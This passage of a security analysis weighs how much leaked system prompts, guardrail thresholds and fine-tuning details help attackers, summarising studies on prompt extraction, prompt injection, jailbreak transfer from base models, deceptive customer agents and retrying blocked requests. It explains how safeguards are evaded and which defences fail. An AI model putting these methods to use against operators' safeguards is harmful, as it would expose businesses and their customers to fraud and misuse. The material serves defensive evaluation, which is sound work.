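Most of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. On similarity, the two studies report fairly close cuts of 6% and 11%, while the 71% is for keywords. With the instruction in place, the bank's assistant might stop naming its transfer function but still explain that it handles payments and sends customers with large ones to a branch. That description would score high on similarity but give an attacker few of the details.

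Similarity scores also have a baseline well above zero. In the same defence test, output2prompt scored 42.40 on similarity while recovering only 1.11% of the keywords. The baseline is probably higher in Zheng and colleagues' test, because they built its "true" prompts from their earlier extractions. Those prompts consist largely of general principles and common refusals, which a model might describe without drawing on its prompt. They point out that no defence brought any model below 0.5, but some of that score would probably remain even if nothing leaked.

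The size of the keyword result is uncertain too. ExtraHerO's undefended score was 49.90% in the defence test but 30.89% in the main experiment, and Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also didn't adapt the attack to get round the instruction, which a determined attacker would do.

The instruction did little against methods that work from ordinary answers. PRSA's scores rose slightly, from 5.36% to 7.42% on keywords and from 58.38 to 61.00 on similarity. A plain instruction therefore seems worth adding to hide specific details, but it can't hide the behavior customers see when they use the assistant.

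### Rewriting the prompt

A better-written instruction may make a system prompt harder to extract. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, selected 46 prompts that models did not reveal when asked directly. When they presented the same request as a formatting task, the models often complied. As a defence, they had a reasoning model rewrite each prompt once, before use, to replace a loose request for secrecy with explicit rules that took priority over any user request.

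The rewrite cut the leak rate for structured formats from 74% to 11% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 98% to 67% on GPT-4.1-mini, and only from 96% to 76% on the open-weight LLaMA-3-8B. An operator would have to test the rewrite on its own model before relying on it.

These rates are not comparable with similarity scores because Sahu and colleagues counted any disclosure as a leak, even a paraphrase or a fragment. Revealing one policy counted the same as revealing everything. One model both rewrote the prompts and judged the leaks, although the researchers checked a sample of its judgments by hand.

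Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, automate the search for protective wording. They leave the original prompt P alone and add an ending S, which a language model proposes and improves over several rounds. The aim is to

minimise L(P + S), subject to U(P + S) ≥ τ

where L measures leakage under 50 attack queries, U measures how well the assistant still does its job, and τ is the lowest acceptable value of U, for example 0.9. Without the condition on U, the search could settle on an ending that made the assistant refuse everything.

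L is a smoothed version of the worst result among the 50 attacks, and the smoothing means it would be about 0.39 even if nothing leaked. The search can stop when L falls below 0.65, although a single attack could still recover well over half of the prompt's words in order. Jawad and Brunel report that their endings leaked less than standard defences without harming normal use. But L counts overlapping words, so the search favours endings that prevent copying and may miss leaks that paraphrase the prompt.

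### Detecting the questions and filtering the answers

Other defences work outside the prompt. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, which inspects users' questions before they reach the model. A classifier first scores each question separately and can block it immediately. AdvGuard then links similar questions from the same session and looks for unusually large groups. A second classifier examines how the questions in a group connect, to distinguish repeated probing from ordinary repetition, such as a customer who keeps rewording a letter.

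In tests that mixed four kinds of attack with ordinary questions, AdvGuard caught between 91.14% and 100% of the attack questions and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary ones. PromptGuard, an existing detector, caught about 35% of the questions from one automated attack.

One in ten questions in these tests was hostile, but a bank would probably see a much smaller share. If one in 1,000 were hostile, a false-positive rate of 3.4% would mean about 34 wrongly flagged questions for every attack. In most of the tests, though, the false-positive rate was below 1%.

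AdvGuard needs at least 30 linked questions before it analyses a group. The agent in *Just Ask* had only 20 attempts per model, although some attempts took several messages, and it succeeded against most models after one. Against an attacker like that, AdvGuard depends almost entirely on its first classifier. On its own, that classifier caught at least 95% of attack questions in one set of tests but only 69% in another that used longer conversations. The design also assumes that the attacker doesn't spread the questions over several accounts.

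Nayan and colleagues compared AdvGuard with four other defences, using two automated attacks on four open models. The ranges below cover all eight combinations:

| Defence | Share of prompts copied exactly | Similarity to the true prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73–0.95 | 0.81–0.99 |
| Reminders before and after the user's message | 0.22–0.93 | 0.64–0.99 |
| Filter that removes prompt text from answers | 0.00–0.19 | 0.33–0.63 |
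| Prompt replaced with an obscured version | 0.00–0.04 | 0.09–0.30 |
| PromptKeeper, which replaces suspicious answers | 0.00–0.01 | 0.01–0.22 |
| AdvGuard | 0.00–0.01 | 0.02–0.25 |

The output filter stops most exact copies but lets a good deal of the meaning through, probably because a paraphrase contains little text for the filter to match. PromptKeeper goes further by having the model write a new answer with a dummy prompt whenever the original answer appears to depend on the hidden prompt.

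The four models were GPT-2, Falcon3, LLaMA 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, all well behind the best commercial models of 2026. The "secret" prompts came from a public collection, so the newer models may have seen them in training. The ranking of the defences is therefore more useful than the exact scores.

Many operators also can't use some of the strongest defenses. PromptKeeper needs the probabilities that the model assigns to its words, and Jawad and Brunel note that obscuring a prompt often requires access to the model's internals. An operator that rents a closed model may have neither, but it can still rewrite its prompt, inspect incoming questions and filter the answers.

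## How much does knowing the system prompt help an attacker?

Suppose an attacker has the bank's exact system prompt. According to *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), a leaked prompt doesn't have to contain anything harmful, and its value to an attacker is the privileged information in it. Most of that information is useful only if something else in the system also fails.

### What each part of a prompt allows

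Credentials are the most dangerous thing a prompt can contain. If the bank's developers had pasted the payments key into the prompt, anyone who read it could send requests directly to the payments system, as long as the key was still valid and the system accepted requests from outside the bank. In the example, the bank keeps the key with the tool's settings, so someone who stole only the prompt wouldn't have it.

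A business rule tells an attacker what restriction to get around but gives no access. Customers can learn the limit of €5,000 a day by asking. OWASP warns that attackers who learn such a limit can exceed it, but they would also have to persuade the model to ignore the rule, and the payments code would have to lack its own check. Exceptions to a rule are more useful to an attacker. If the prompt waived the limit for payments that a branch had approved, an attacker would know to claim branch approval, though this would work only if the assistant accepted the claim without checking it.

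Refusal criteria show which requests the prompt forbids and which it doesn't mention. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a prompt bans offensive content, external links and running code, and an attacker who has read it uses prompt injection to override the bans. The attacker then runs code on the system, which is possible only because the application could already run code. Zheng and colleagues found anti-jailbreak rules and the scope of content filters in prompts they extracted from coding and search assistants. They suggest that an attacker could use these to plan a way round the defences.

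A prompt may also describe what each role can do, for example that branch staff can raise a customer's limit. An attacker then knows which role to pose as, or whose account to steal. Posing as staff won't work if the application checks roles through its login system, but it may work if the model decides who counts as staff.

The tool descriptions would include the transfer function's name and its parameters, such as the amount and recipient. An attacker could plant an instruction that names the function and fills in every parameter correctly. The model would still have to obey, and the program code would have to carry out the request with the bank's key. Knowing the names may not save the attacker much work, because the model already has the same descriptions in its input. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*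 that the agent's input already contains most of what an attack needs, so the injected text only has to steer the model towards using it.

Researchers often assume that attackers know the tools anyway. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), even the less informed of two attackers knows the tool names and lacks only the details of the defence. Success rates from tests like this already include any benefit from knowing the names.

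OWASP concludes that the real risk lies in failures such as weak access checks or secrets stored in the wrong place, not in the disclosure of a system prompt. Those failures are what make serious harm possible, but a leak could still make them easier to exploit. A few researchers have tried to measure by how much.

### An apparent gain of 63 points

Li and colleagues tested whether extracted prompts make prompt injection more successful. The target was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, running the 150 system prompts from the extraction tests. The attacker's goal was to make it print a fixed, harmless phrase. The attack succeeded in 13.33% of trials without an extracted prompt and in 76.67% with ExtraHerO's version, so the adversarial utility, the difference between the two rates, was

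76.67 − 13.33 = 63.34 percentage points.

Those rates would correspond to 20 and 115 successes if each of the 150 prompts had one trial. The other extraction methods also raised the success rate:

| Source of the extracted prompt | Structural keywords recovered | Injection success | Adversarial utility (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extracted prompt | – | 13.33% | – |
| output2prompt | 0.34% | 40.67% | 27.34 |
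| PRSA | 4.79% | 52.67% | 39.34 |
| Simple direct requests | 16.53% | 54.00% | 40.67 |
| RememberTheStart, which exploits models' tendency to complete a text | 19.96% | 66.67% | 53.34 |
| T-GPS | 10.38% | 70.67% | 57.34 |
| ExtraHerO | 30.89% | 76.67% | 63.34 |

In their discussion, Li and colleagues put the smallest improvement at 6.67%, which doesn't match the 27.34 points in their own results.

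A bigger problem is that the attacks with and without an extracted prompt used different wording. The attack without one told the model to ignore its earlier instructions, a common opening that developers train models to resist. The attack with one instead asked for the phrase as an acknowledgement of some text, and supplied the extracted prompt as that text. A model might agree to acknowledge almost any text, accurate or not. The 63.34 points therefore combine the effects of better wording, of attaching any text at all, and of the information in that text.

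The output2prompt result roughly indicates how much the information contributed. Its reconstructions contained almost none of the target's distinctive terms, yet they came with a gain of 27.34 points. They may have helped a little by describing the assistant's general purpose, but any user can find that out by asking. The other 36 points are better evidence that content matters, because they are the difference between the worst reconstructions and the best, with the same wording around both.

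Even so, recovering more keywords did not always lead to more success. T-GPS recovered fewer than simple requests did, but its prompts worked 16.67 points more often. One possible reason is that simple requests sometimes return nothing resembling a prompt. The reconstructions also differ in length and layout, either of which could affect the model's response.

Li and colleagues argue that poor reconstructions succeed because an attack needs only the most important constraints in a prompt and can work despite errors in the rest. But output2prompt recovered hardly any constraints, so its result fits the wording explanation at least as well.

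The figures are also limited evidence about a bank, because the goal was only to make GPT-4o print a harmless sentence. The model had little reason to refuse, and there was no other check to stop it. Persuading the bank's assistant to break its transfer rule would be a harder test.

The researchers made a fairer comparison on the six phone, browser and computer agents. The attacker controlled a web page and wanted the agent to abandon its task. Both versions of the injection opened with the same sentence, but the informed version named a specific action, which another model had picked out of the extracted prompt. Li and colleagues report in their summary that ExtraHerO improved adversarial utility on agents by an average of 30.5%, apparently compared with the other extraction methods. Those methods usually recovered no keywords from agents, so they probably couldn't supply a usable action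 name. This is reasonable evidence that one correct detail about a tool can help an attacker, at least when the aim is to disrupt a task.

### An experiment that would isolate the information

A better experiment would keep the wording, the goal and the number of attempts the same in every trial and change only the attached text. The researchers would attach the target's own prompt in some trials and a prompt of similar length from an unrelated assistant in others. With ASR standing for the attack success rate, the value of the information would then be

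ASR(own prompt) − ASR(unrelated prompt).

Li and colleagues could run a version of this by shuffling the 150 prompts they have already extracted so that every attack carries the wrong one. If the shuffled attacks still succeeded 70% of the time, ExtraHerO's information would have added less than 7 percentage points. If they succeeded 15% of the time, it would account for nearly the whole gain.

But a skilled attacker who had read the prompt would write a different attack, which this experiment's fixed wording wouldn't allow. A second test could give two attackers the same tools and number of attempts, but give the prompt to only one. The goal should be a forbidden action with a result that researchers can check, such as a transfer of more than €5,000 between test accounts.

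### Knowing a company's rules

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating how much knowing the business rules helps an attacker. Its system, CRAFT, uses several models to play a dishonest customer. One picks out the relevant parts of the company's policy, others plan what the customer should claim and leave out, and the last one holds the conversation. For example, a customer with a non-refundable ticket might claim to have bought insurance and avoid mentioning the type of fare. To plan this, the attacker has to know which facts the policy depends on.

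With GPT-4o as both the customer and the airline's agent, CRAFT obtained a forbidden action in 70.0% of trials. Without the model that reads the policy, the rate fell to 55.0%. A customer who asked without any strategy succeeded in 42.5%. The planning models work from the policy reader's summary, so removing the reader probably removed their knowledge of the policy, although Nakash and colleagues do not say this explicitly.

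The 15-point difference amounts to 12 of 80 trials, and those were four runs each of only 20 cases, so chance could explain much of it. Strategy seems to have mattered more than knowing the rules. When the researchers kept the policy reader but removed the model that plans the deception, success fell to 46.6%, barely above the rate for the customer with no strategy.

A second test used a shop whose policy required the agent to verify a customer's identity before any sensitive action. CRAFT had access to this rule too, but it succeeded in only 2.5% of trials when GPT-4o ran both the attacker and the agent. In the airline cases, the attacker succeeded by getting the agent to accept a false statement, whereas the shop's agent was required to check the customer's identity. This protection was not entirely reliable, since the same attacker succeeded in 31.7% of trials against Qwen2.5-70B, an open-weight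 model.

CRAFT had full access to the policies, which is realistic when a company publishes its terms. An attacker would then learn little from a leaked prompt unless it contained internal exceptions that customers never see.

### Watching an agent's tool calls

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, tested a different kind of inside knowledge, namely which tools an agent calls and in what order. VeriGrey is a tool for defenders that looks for successful prompt injections. It records these calls after each attempt and builds on the attempts that produced new behaviour. The calls also show how far an attempt got, which is information a black-box tester lacks. In a test on Google's Gemini CLI, the agent twice accepted a request to collect login keys but failed to complete it. The record showed what the agent had tried, and a later attempt succeeded.

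Zhang and colleagues compared VeriGrey with a black-box tester on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which agents handle email, banking, travel and team chat. With GPT-4.1 as the model, VeriGrey achieved 70.7% of the attacker's goals and the black-box tester achieved 37.7%. A goal counted as achieved if any attempt succeeded, and each test allowed up to 100 runs for about nine goals, so these figures are not comparable with the single-attempt rates in the other studies. VeriGrey's advantage was smaller on two other models, at 10.6 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14.1 for Qwen-3 235B.

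The tool calls account for only part of VeriGrey's lead. VeriGrey also disguises each malicious request as a necessary step in the user's task, while the black-box tester rewrites its attempts at random. When Zhang and colleagues removed the tool-call record, success with GPT-4.1 fell by 11.1 points to 59.6%. When they removed the disguise instead, it fell by 26.7 points to 44.0% (the paper gives the drop as 25.8). Most of the gain came from the disguise, which requires a good guess at what the user has asked for but no access to the system prompt. The tool-call record mattered most for the hardest goals, where removing it halved success from 43.3% to 21.6%.

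The researchers then repeated the comparison with four defences, on about a third of the tasks:

| Defence | Goals achieved by VeriGrey | Goals achieved by black-box tester | User tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 41.2% | 85.0% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 65.2% | 17.4% | 86.5% |
| Mark tool results as data | 67.6% | 36.4% | 81.0% |
| Classifier that detects injections | 21.6% | 5.2% | 50.4% |
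| Allow only the tools the task needs | 17.4% | 12.8% | 81.7% |

Repeating the user's request looks strong against the black-box tester but weak against VeriGrey, so an operator who tested only with the former would badly overestimate the protection it gives. Restricting the tools worked against both testers and reduced VeriGrey's lead to 4.6 points, presumably because an agent that has been persuaded still can't act without the tool it needs. The classifier also stopped most attacks, but it prevented the agent from finishing many ordinary tasks.

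A leaked system prompt could help an attacker build a copy of the bank's assistant and watch the copy's tool calls without alerting the bank. It would not let them see the original agent's tool calls, as VeriGrey does. Zhang and colleagues tested each agent directly, so their results don't show how well an attack first tested on a copy would work on the original.

VeriGrey was also tested on newer models with OpenClaw, the personal agent whose settings an infostealer copied. Of ten malicious add-ons taken from OpenClaw's public marketplace, only one worked in its original form on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 or Kimi-K2.5. After VeriGrey rewrote them, with up to 20 runs for each, nine worked on Claude Opus 4.6, eight on GPT-5.2 and ten on Kimi-K2.5. Models from the past year were therefore still vulnerable to a well-made attack. But this test had no black-box tester for comparison, so it can't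 show how much VeriGrey's inside view of the agent contributed.

### Skill as a substitute for knowledge

Hofer and colleagues found that a capable attacker may gain nothing from knowing exactly what the user has asked for. They used AgentDojo and an automated method in which one model writes injections, another scores the agent's response, and the first tries again. In one condition, the attacking model knew the user's exact task and details such as file names, and prepared an injection for that case. In the other, it prepared reusable text on a small set of sample tasks. The table shows how often single attempts succeeded:

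| Model writing the attacks | Target | Exact task known | Exact task unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-4B | 36.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3-4B | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 4.5% | 4.7% |

The weaker attacker did 25.9 points better against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, when it knew the task, while the stronger attacker did no better. If leaked prompts work the same way, they would help unskilled attackers most, and they would become less useful as attackers got access to better models.

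Every attacker in this study already knew the agent's prompt templates and tools, so the results show the effect of knowing the task, not the system prompt. The uninformed attacker had also practised on email, banking and team-chat tasks. On travel tasks, which it hadn't practised, GPT-5's reusable attacks against GPT-5 never worked. An attacker may therefore still need some knowledge of what an assistant does, although a user can usually get that from the assistant itself.

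### Choosing whom to attack

Adversarial utility compares attacks on the same target, so it doesn't measure how a leak helps an attacker choose targets. Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *PolicySniff* that an attacker who knows which agents act without asking for confirmation can concentrate on those.

Suppose 100 banks run similar assistants, and ten of them make transfers without asking the customer to confirm. An injection works in 30% of attempts on those ten and never on the others. An attacker who picks banks at random would succeed in 3% of attempts, and one who knows the settings would succeed in 30%, even though no assistant has become easier to fool. Knowing the settings helps less if the attacker can easily try all 100 banks, and more if each failure risks alerting a bank.

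Fu and colleagues showed that an outsider can discover such a setting without seeing any prompts or answers. Their program ran on the same graphics processor as the agent and measured small delays in its own work. It identified which of two approval settings was active with 94.17% accuracy, averaged over the two settings. But the attacker had to know both possible settings and the agent's task in advance. The measurements also roughly tripled the agent's median response time, from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an operator might notice. The researchers did not test whether an injection would succeed.

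## What do guardrail settings reveal?

An attacker whose prompts make the bank's assistant break a rule still has to get the messages past its guardrails. The bank's guardrail settings include the 0.80 threshold, the choice of classifier, the policy it applies, the kinds of content it checks and what happens after a block.

### What each setting tells an attacker

An attacker who knows the classifier's name can estimate how strict the guardrail is, if anyone has published test results for it. *SkillHarm* (2026) compares two general-purpose models as guardrails that check each step an agent takes. GPT-5.6 Terra missed 4% to 12% of successful attacks, depending on the type of attack, but blocked 40% to 42% of runs in which no attack succeeded. Sonnet 5 missed 36% to 44% and blocked 14% to 26%, so an attacker would rather face it. If the classifier is open-weight, the attacker can also download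 a copy and study it in private.

The policy text describes what the classifier should stop or allow. Developers publish some of this themselves. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's statement that the model's safeguards let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. More detailed policies can be sensitive. Anthropic explains that when a US nuclear agency listed warning signs of conversations about building nuclear weapons, it had to write the list at a classification level that allowed sharing. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the classifier Anthropic built from the list caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries in tests.

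A policy also shows which topics have little protection. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the head of testing at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares attacks on a single model. His team needed about five hours to get past its safeguards on biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harmful topics. Reading the policy would save an attacker little time on those other topics, because they could find the same weakness by trying for ten minutes.

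Knowing which channels a guardrail checks can matter more than knowing its threshold. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested a guardrail that read only text, so it missed requests sent as images. Its largest measured benefit was 63 percentage points under the usual scoring. When the researchers scored it on what an attacker would send, that benefit shrank to 3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The model's own training still produced refusals, which a results table might wrongly credit to the guardrail. If the bank's guardrail ignored uploaded photos, its text threshold would not matter to an attacker who used them.

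The response to a blocked request can also reveal information. A refusal that gives a reason helps an honest customer reword a harmless question, but it helps an attacker in the same way. *FORK* (2026) describes a guardrail that aims to help users recover from a refusal while disclosing as little as possible. Other responses are hidden from users. Anthropic runs stronger classifiers offline to find jailbreak attempts, and exempts some users from the restrictions that its real-time classifiers impose. An attacker who obtained a leaked list of exempt users would know which accounts to steal.

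The operator must also decide what to do with messages that the guardrail can't check. Uber's guardrail rejects prompts longer than 4,096 tokens, which make up 2.1% of its production traffic, according to Pal and colleagues. If it let them through, anyone who knew the limit could easily bypass the guardrail.

A written setting may not match what the system does. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One apparently successful attack on them depended on a bug that sent users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

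### What a threshold trades

Suppose the bank's assistant receives 10,000 honest messages and 100 attacks a day. With these invented error rates, the bank could choose among the following thresholds:

| Threshold τ | Attacks missed, out of 100 | Honest messages blocked, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5 | 300 |
| 0.80 | 15 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 5 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 would stop ten more attacks a day but wrongly block 250 more messages. A bank might accept that trade-off for transfers but not for questions about opening hours.

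An attacker who sees only whether a message gets through gains little from learning that τ is 0.80, because a block already shows that the score reached the threshold. The number is more useful to an attacker who can also see scores, either because the service returns them or because the attacker has a copy of the classifier. That attacker can tell a draft that narrowly failed, at 0.82, from one that failed by a wide margin, at 0.99. With a copy, the attacker can also test drafts privately and discard the failures, so the bank never sees the blocks that might have alerted it. Outsiders can also approximate a guardrail from its decisions, so secrecy only partly protects these settings.

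Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds for their input and output classifiers together. They tried many combinations and looked for the one that would

maximise TPR(τ_in, τ_out), subject to FPR(τ_in, τ_out) ≤ the limit,

where TPR is the share of jailbreak attempts caught and FPR is the share of harmless requests blocked. They set a separate limit for each of three test sets. On multi-turn conversations, for example, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate.

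An early prototype designed mainly for robustness refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product. An improved version with the same content rules wrongly blocked about 1.74%. Different thresholds explain only part of this drop, because the team also expanded its descriptions of harmless content and trained on more varied examples. A better classifier can block less harmless content and miss less harmful content at the same time, so a leaked threshold is a poor guide to how strong a guardrail is.

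The effect of the same threshold can also change over time. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A classifier's operating point is the pair of true-positive and false-positive rates that its threshold produces. If a model update at least doubles the false-positive rate, the guardrail "fails closed" and blocks too many harmless requests. If the rate falls by half or more, it "fails open". An attacker who had learned the threshold before the update would then misjudge what gets through, even though the threshold itself had not changed.

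Some guardrails have no published threshold. The classifier in Uber's guardrail outputs one token, allow or block, and Pal and colleagues describe no score behind it. When they added a blocklist to the allowlist, wrong approvals fell from 4.7% to 2.0% but wrong blocks rose from 3.6% to 8.2%, the same trade-off as setting a stricter threshold. An attacker would therefore want the lists more than any other setting in this design.

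### Uber's test of informed attackers

Pal and colleagues tested this in an appendix to their October 2026 paper by having six AI models attack the guardrail: Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Luna, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The attackers had one of three levels of knowledge: the general architecture, the exact model and prompt structure, or the verbatim list of allowed intents. An attacker that failed at first could try again over several turns.

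The list helped attackers most, but the guardrail still blocked over 85% of attacks by the most capable model when that model had the list, and at least 90% in every other scenario. Knowing the exact model did not further help an attacker who already knew that a guardrail was there.

Anyone can download Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model the guardrail runs on. But an attacker who has the model without the fixed instructions and policy text can't reliably predict the guardrail's decisions, because that text makes up about 93% of the tokens the classifier reads.

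The list shows an attacker which requests the guardrail treats as legitimate, and therefore what a forbidden request would need to look like to get through. Just attaching a forbidden request to a permitted one probably won't get it past the guardrail, which blocked 92.2% of such combined messages in the main benchmark. However, a program assembled those messages in advance, so the result is weak evidence of how well the guardrail would stop an attacker who reads the list and adapts.

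The appendix omits much of what a reader would need to judge the result: the number of attacks, the number of turns, separate rates for each level of knowledge and the name of the most capable model. Both "over 85%" and "at least 90%" are lower limits, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the list helped. Every attacker also knew at least the general architecture, so it's unknown how much the list would help an attacker compared with having no inside knowledge.

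The figures are harder to interpret because the attacking models refused to write between 17% and 71% of first-turn attacks, and Pal and colleagues don't say whether they counted these refusals as blocked attacks. Suppose they did, and 15 of 100 attempts succeeded. If the attacking model refused 17 times, the guardrail stopped 82% of the 83 real attacks. If it refused 71 times, the guardrail stopped only 48% of the remaining 29. If Pal and colleagues excluded refusals, the figures need no such correction, but the attacks that were written may still have been milder than those of a willing human.

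Pal and colleagues consider a leak of the full list fairly unlikely, but the likelihood depends on how an operator stores the list. Uber keeps each assistant's lists in a database that its teams manage through an API, and the Lilli case showed how one flaw can expose a database of settings. Uber released the lists for its benchmark's four test assistants but withheld the exact production prompt, partly for security reasons.

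In production, the guardrail wrongly allows fewer than 2% of interactions. Most of Uber's users aren't trying to defeat it, so the appendix better indicates how it would perform against an attacker.

### What happens after ten attempts

A guardrail that blocks 85% of attacks sounds strong until the attacker tries again. If each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in ten is

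1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80, or 80%.

With a block rate of 90%, it would still be 65%.

Real attempts aren't independent. Suppose 15 of 100 attacks always get through and the other 85 never do. An attacker who picks one at random and sends it ten times has a 15% chance of success, the same as sending it once. Assuming independence therefore overstates the value of repeating the same attack. It can also understate the chance of success for an attacker who learns from each refusal, because later attempts are more likely to succeed.

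Automation lets attackers keep retrying a refused request with little effort. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that when a model refused a dangerous request, AISI's testers sent it thousands of automated prompts until it gave a detailed answer. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

An operator can limit the number of attempts by banning accounts. If the bank closed an account after three blocks, an attacker whose attempts were independent would have a 39% chance of getting one through first (1 − 0.85³). A new account would restart the count, so the ban works only if accounts are hard to obtain.

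OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives some evidence that bans matter. OpenAI switched off its banning system while UK AISI tested its safeguards against biological misuse. Towards the end of the testing, the testers could still find attacks that evaded all the checks, but developing them triggered many warnings. OpenAI argues that its monitoring would probably have led to a ban for anyone else who tried this.

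Uber's 85% figure probably already includes some retries, since the attackers had several turns. If an "attack" in the appendix means a whole conversation, the 80% figure applies to ten conversations, not ten messages. Assuming five independent turns per conversation, the guardrail would need to block about 97% of individual messages to stop 85% of conversations. If an "attack" means a single message, the 85% figure doesn't include retries, and ten messages would be enough to reach 80%. The paper doesn't give enough information to tell which meaning is correct.

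### What developers' own testers knew

Developers have also invited people to attack their classifiers, and they usually report some of what the testers knew. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. They described the system's architecture to participants and, for most of the programme, let them resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

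About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Nobody submitted a strategy that got the model to answer all ten target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, although nine reports did so for more than six. Knowing the general design was therefore not enough for complete success. But this was the prototype that refused 44% of traffic, which would have seriously inconvenienced its users.

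Government testers had far more information. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), details of the architecture, known vulnerabilities, the specific requests that the policy prohibited, and unprotected versions of the model. The testers could also see the classifier's scores as they worked.

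The testers found several weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks, and one discovery led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. Anthropic says live scores helped the testers refine their attacks and the documents helped them decide where to look. OpenAI gave AISI similar help, including its internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, and AISI produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

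This is the best evidence that scores and detailed policies help a skilled attacker, but neither company compared informed testers with equally skilled testers who lacked that information. The government teams also had months of contact with the developers. Testers aren't guaranteed such access for new models. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, AISI did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026.

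*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic system that refused only 0.05% of production traffic. Testers had access to the protected model, sample questions and the grading criteria. The paper doesn't say that they knew the thresholds or could see scores. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. At the rate for Anthropic's previous system, they would have found about 3.7 in the same number of attempts, so the result is encouraging but could partly be luck.

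Anthropic has published many details of this system. A small classifier first reads the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger one, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score gives the small classifier a weight of 0.55 and the larger one 0.45. An outsider can't calculate that score, because it depends on activity inside a model whose weights Anthropic keeps private. The formula is therefore much less useful to an attacker than live scores would be.

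Results from an earlier version of the system show the limits of this kind of test. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a strategy that made the system answer every question in similar detail to an unprotected model. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues don't say what the experts knew about the classifiers, so the experts may have relied more on skill and tools than on inside information.

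## What do model identity and fine-tuning details reveal?

The bank fine-tuned the model behind its guardrails from Larkspur-8B on old customer chats. A full leak of the model row might also include the base model's exact version, the tuning method and the training's purpose. An attacker could practise on a copy of the base model, plant examples in the next round of training data, or look for refusals that the tuning weakened. Knowing the exact model did not further help the attackers who tested Uber's guardrail, but the evidence on main models is more mixed.

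### The base model and its version

An attacker who knows that the bank's assistant was tuned from Larkspur-8B can download the original model and search for jailbreaks in private. If the tuning changed the weights only slightly, a jailbreak that works on the original may also work on the bank's assistant.

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They tuned five versions of each of eight open-weight chat models, using two general instruction datasets, two coding datasets and one set of maths problems. The simulated attacker had the base model's full weights but could not query the tuned model while preparing the attack. The researchers used 100 harmful requests and counted an attempt as a success only if the same text jailbroke both the base and the tuned model. Without a jailbreak, the tuned models complied with almost none of the requests.

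The averages below cover the eight groups of tuned models:

| What the attacker searched on | Method | Average success | Lowest and highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tuned model itself | GCG | 49.8% | 29.6–70.2% |
| The right base model | GCG | 21.9% | 9.4–39.6% |
| The right base model | PGP | 75.9% | 62.6–89.0% |
| The same two models for every target | GCG | 13.1% | 0.6–40.2% |
| No model, only requests in other languages | – | 17.1% | 11.0–25.4% |

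GCG, an established method, uses a model's weights to search for text that makes the model comply. PGP, which Tan and colleagues developed, also looks for patterns in the base model's internal activity that predict whether a jailbreak will still work after fine-tuning.

PGP's 75.9% doesn't show how much an attacker gains by knowing the base model, because PGP differs from the other attacks in both method and source model. The GCG results allow a closer comparison. One GCG attack used the same two models for every target. One of them was Llama-2-7B, so a fair comparison excludes the models tuned from it. On the other seven groups, GCG succeeded 21.5% of the time with the right base model and 9.2% with the fixed pair, a gain of about 12 percentage points. This comparison is still imperfect, since one attack used two models and the other used one.

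The exact version also matters for GCG. Attacks from the fixed pair worked 40.2% of the time on models tuned from Llama-2-7B, but only 0.6% on those tuned from the larger Llama-2-13B and 1.4% on those tuned from Llama-3-8B. An attacker who knew only that a company used "a Llama model" would have gained very little from this method.

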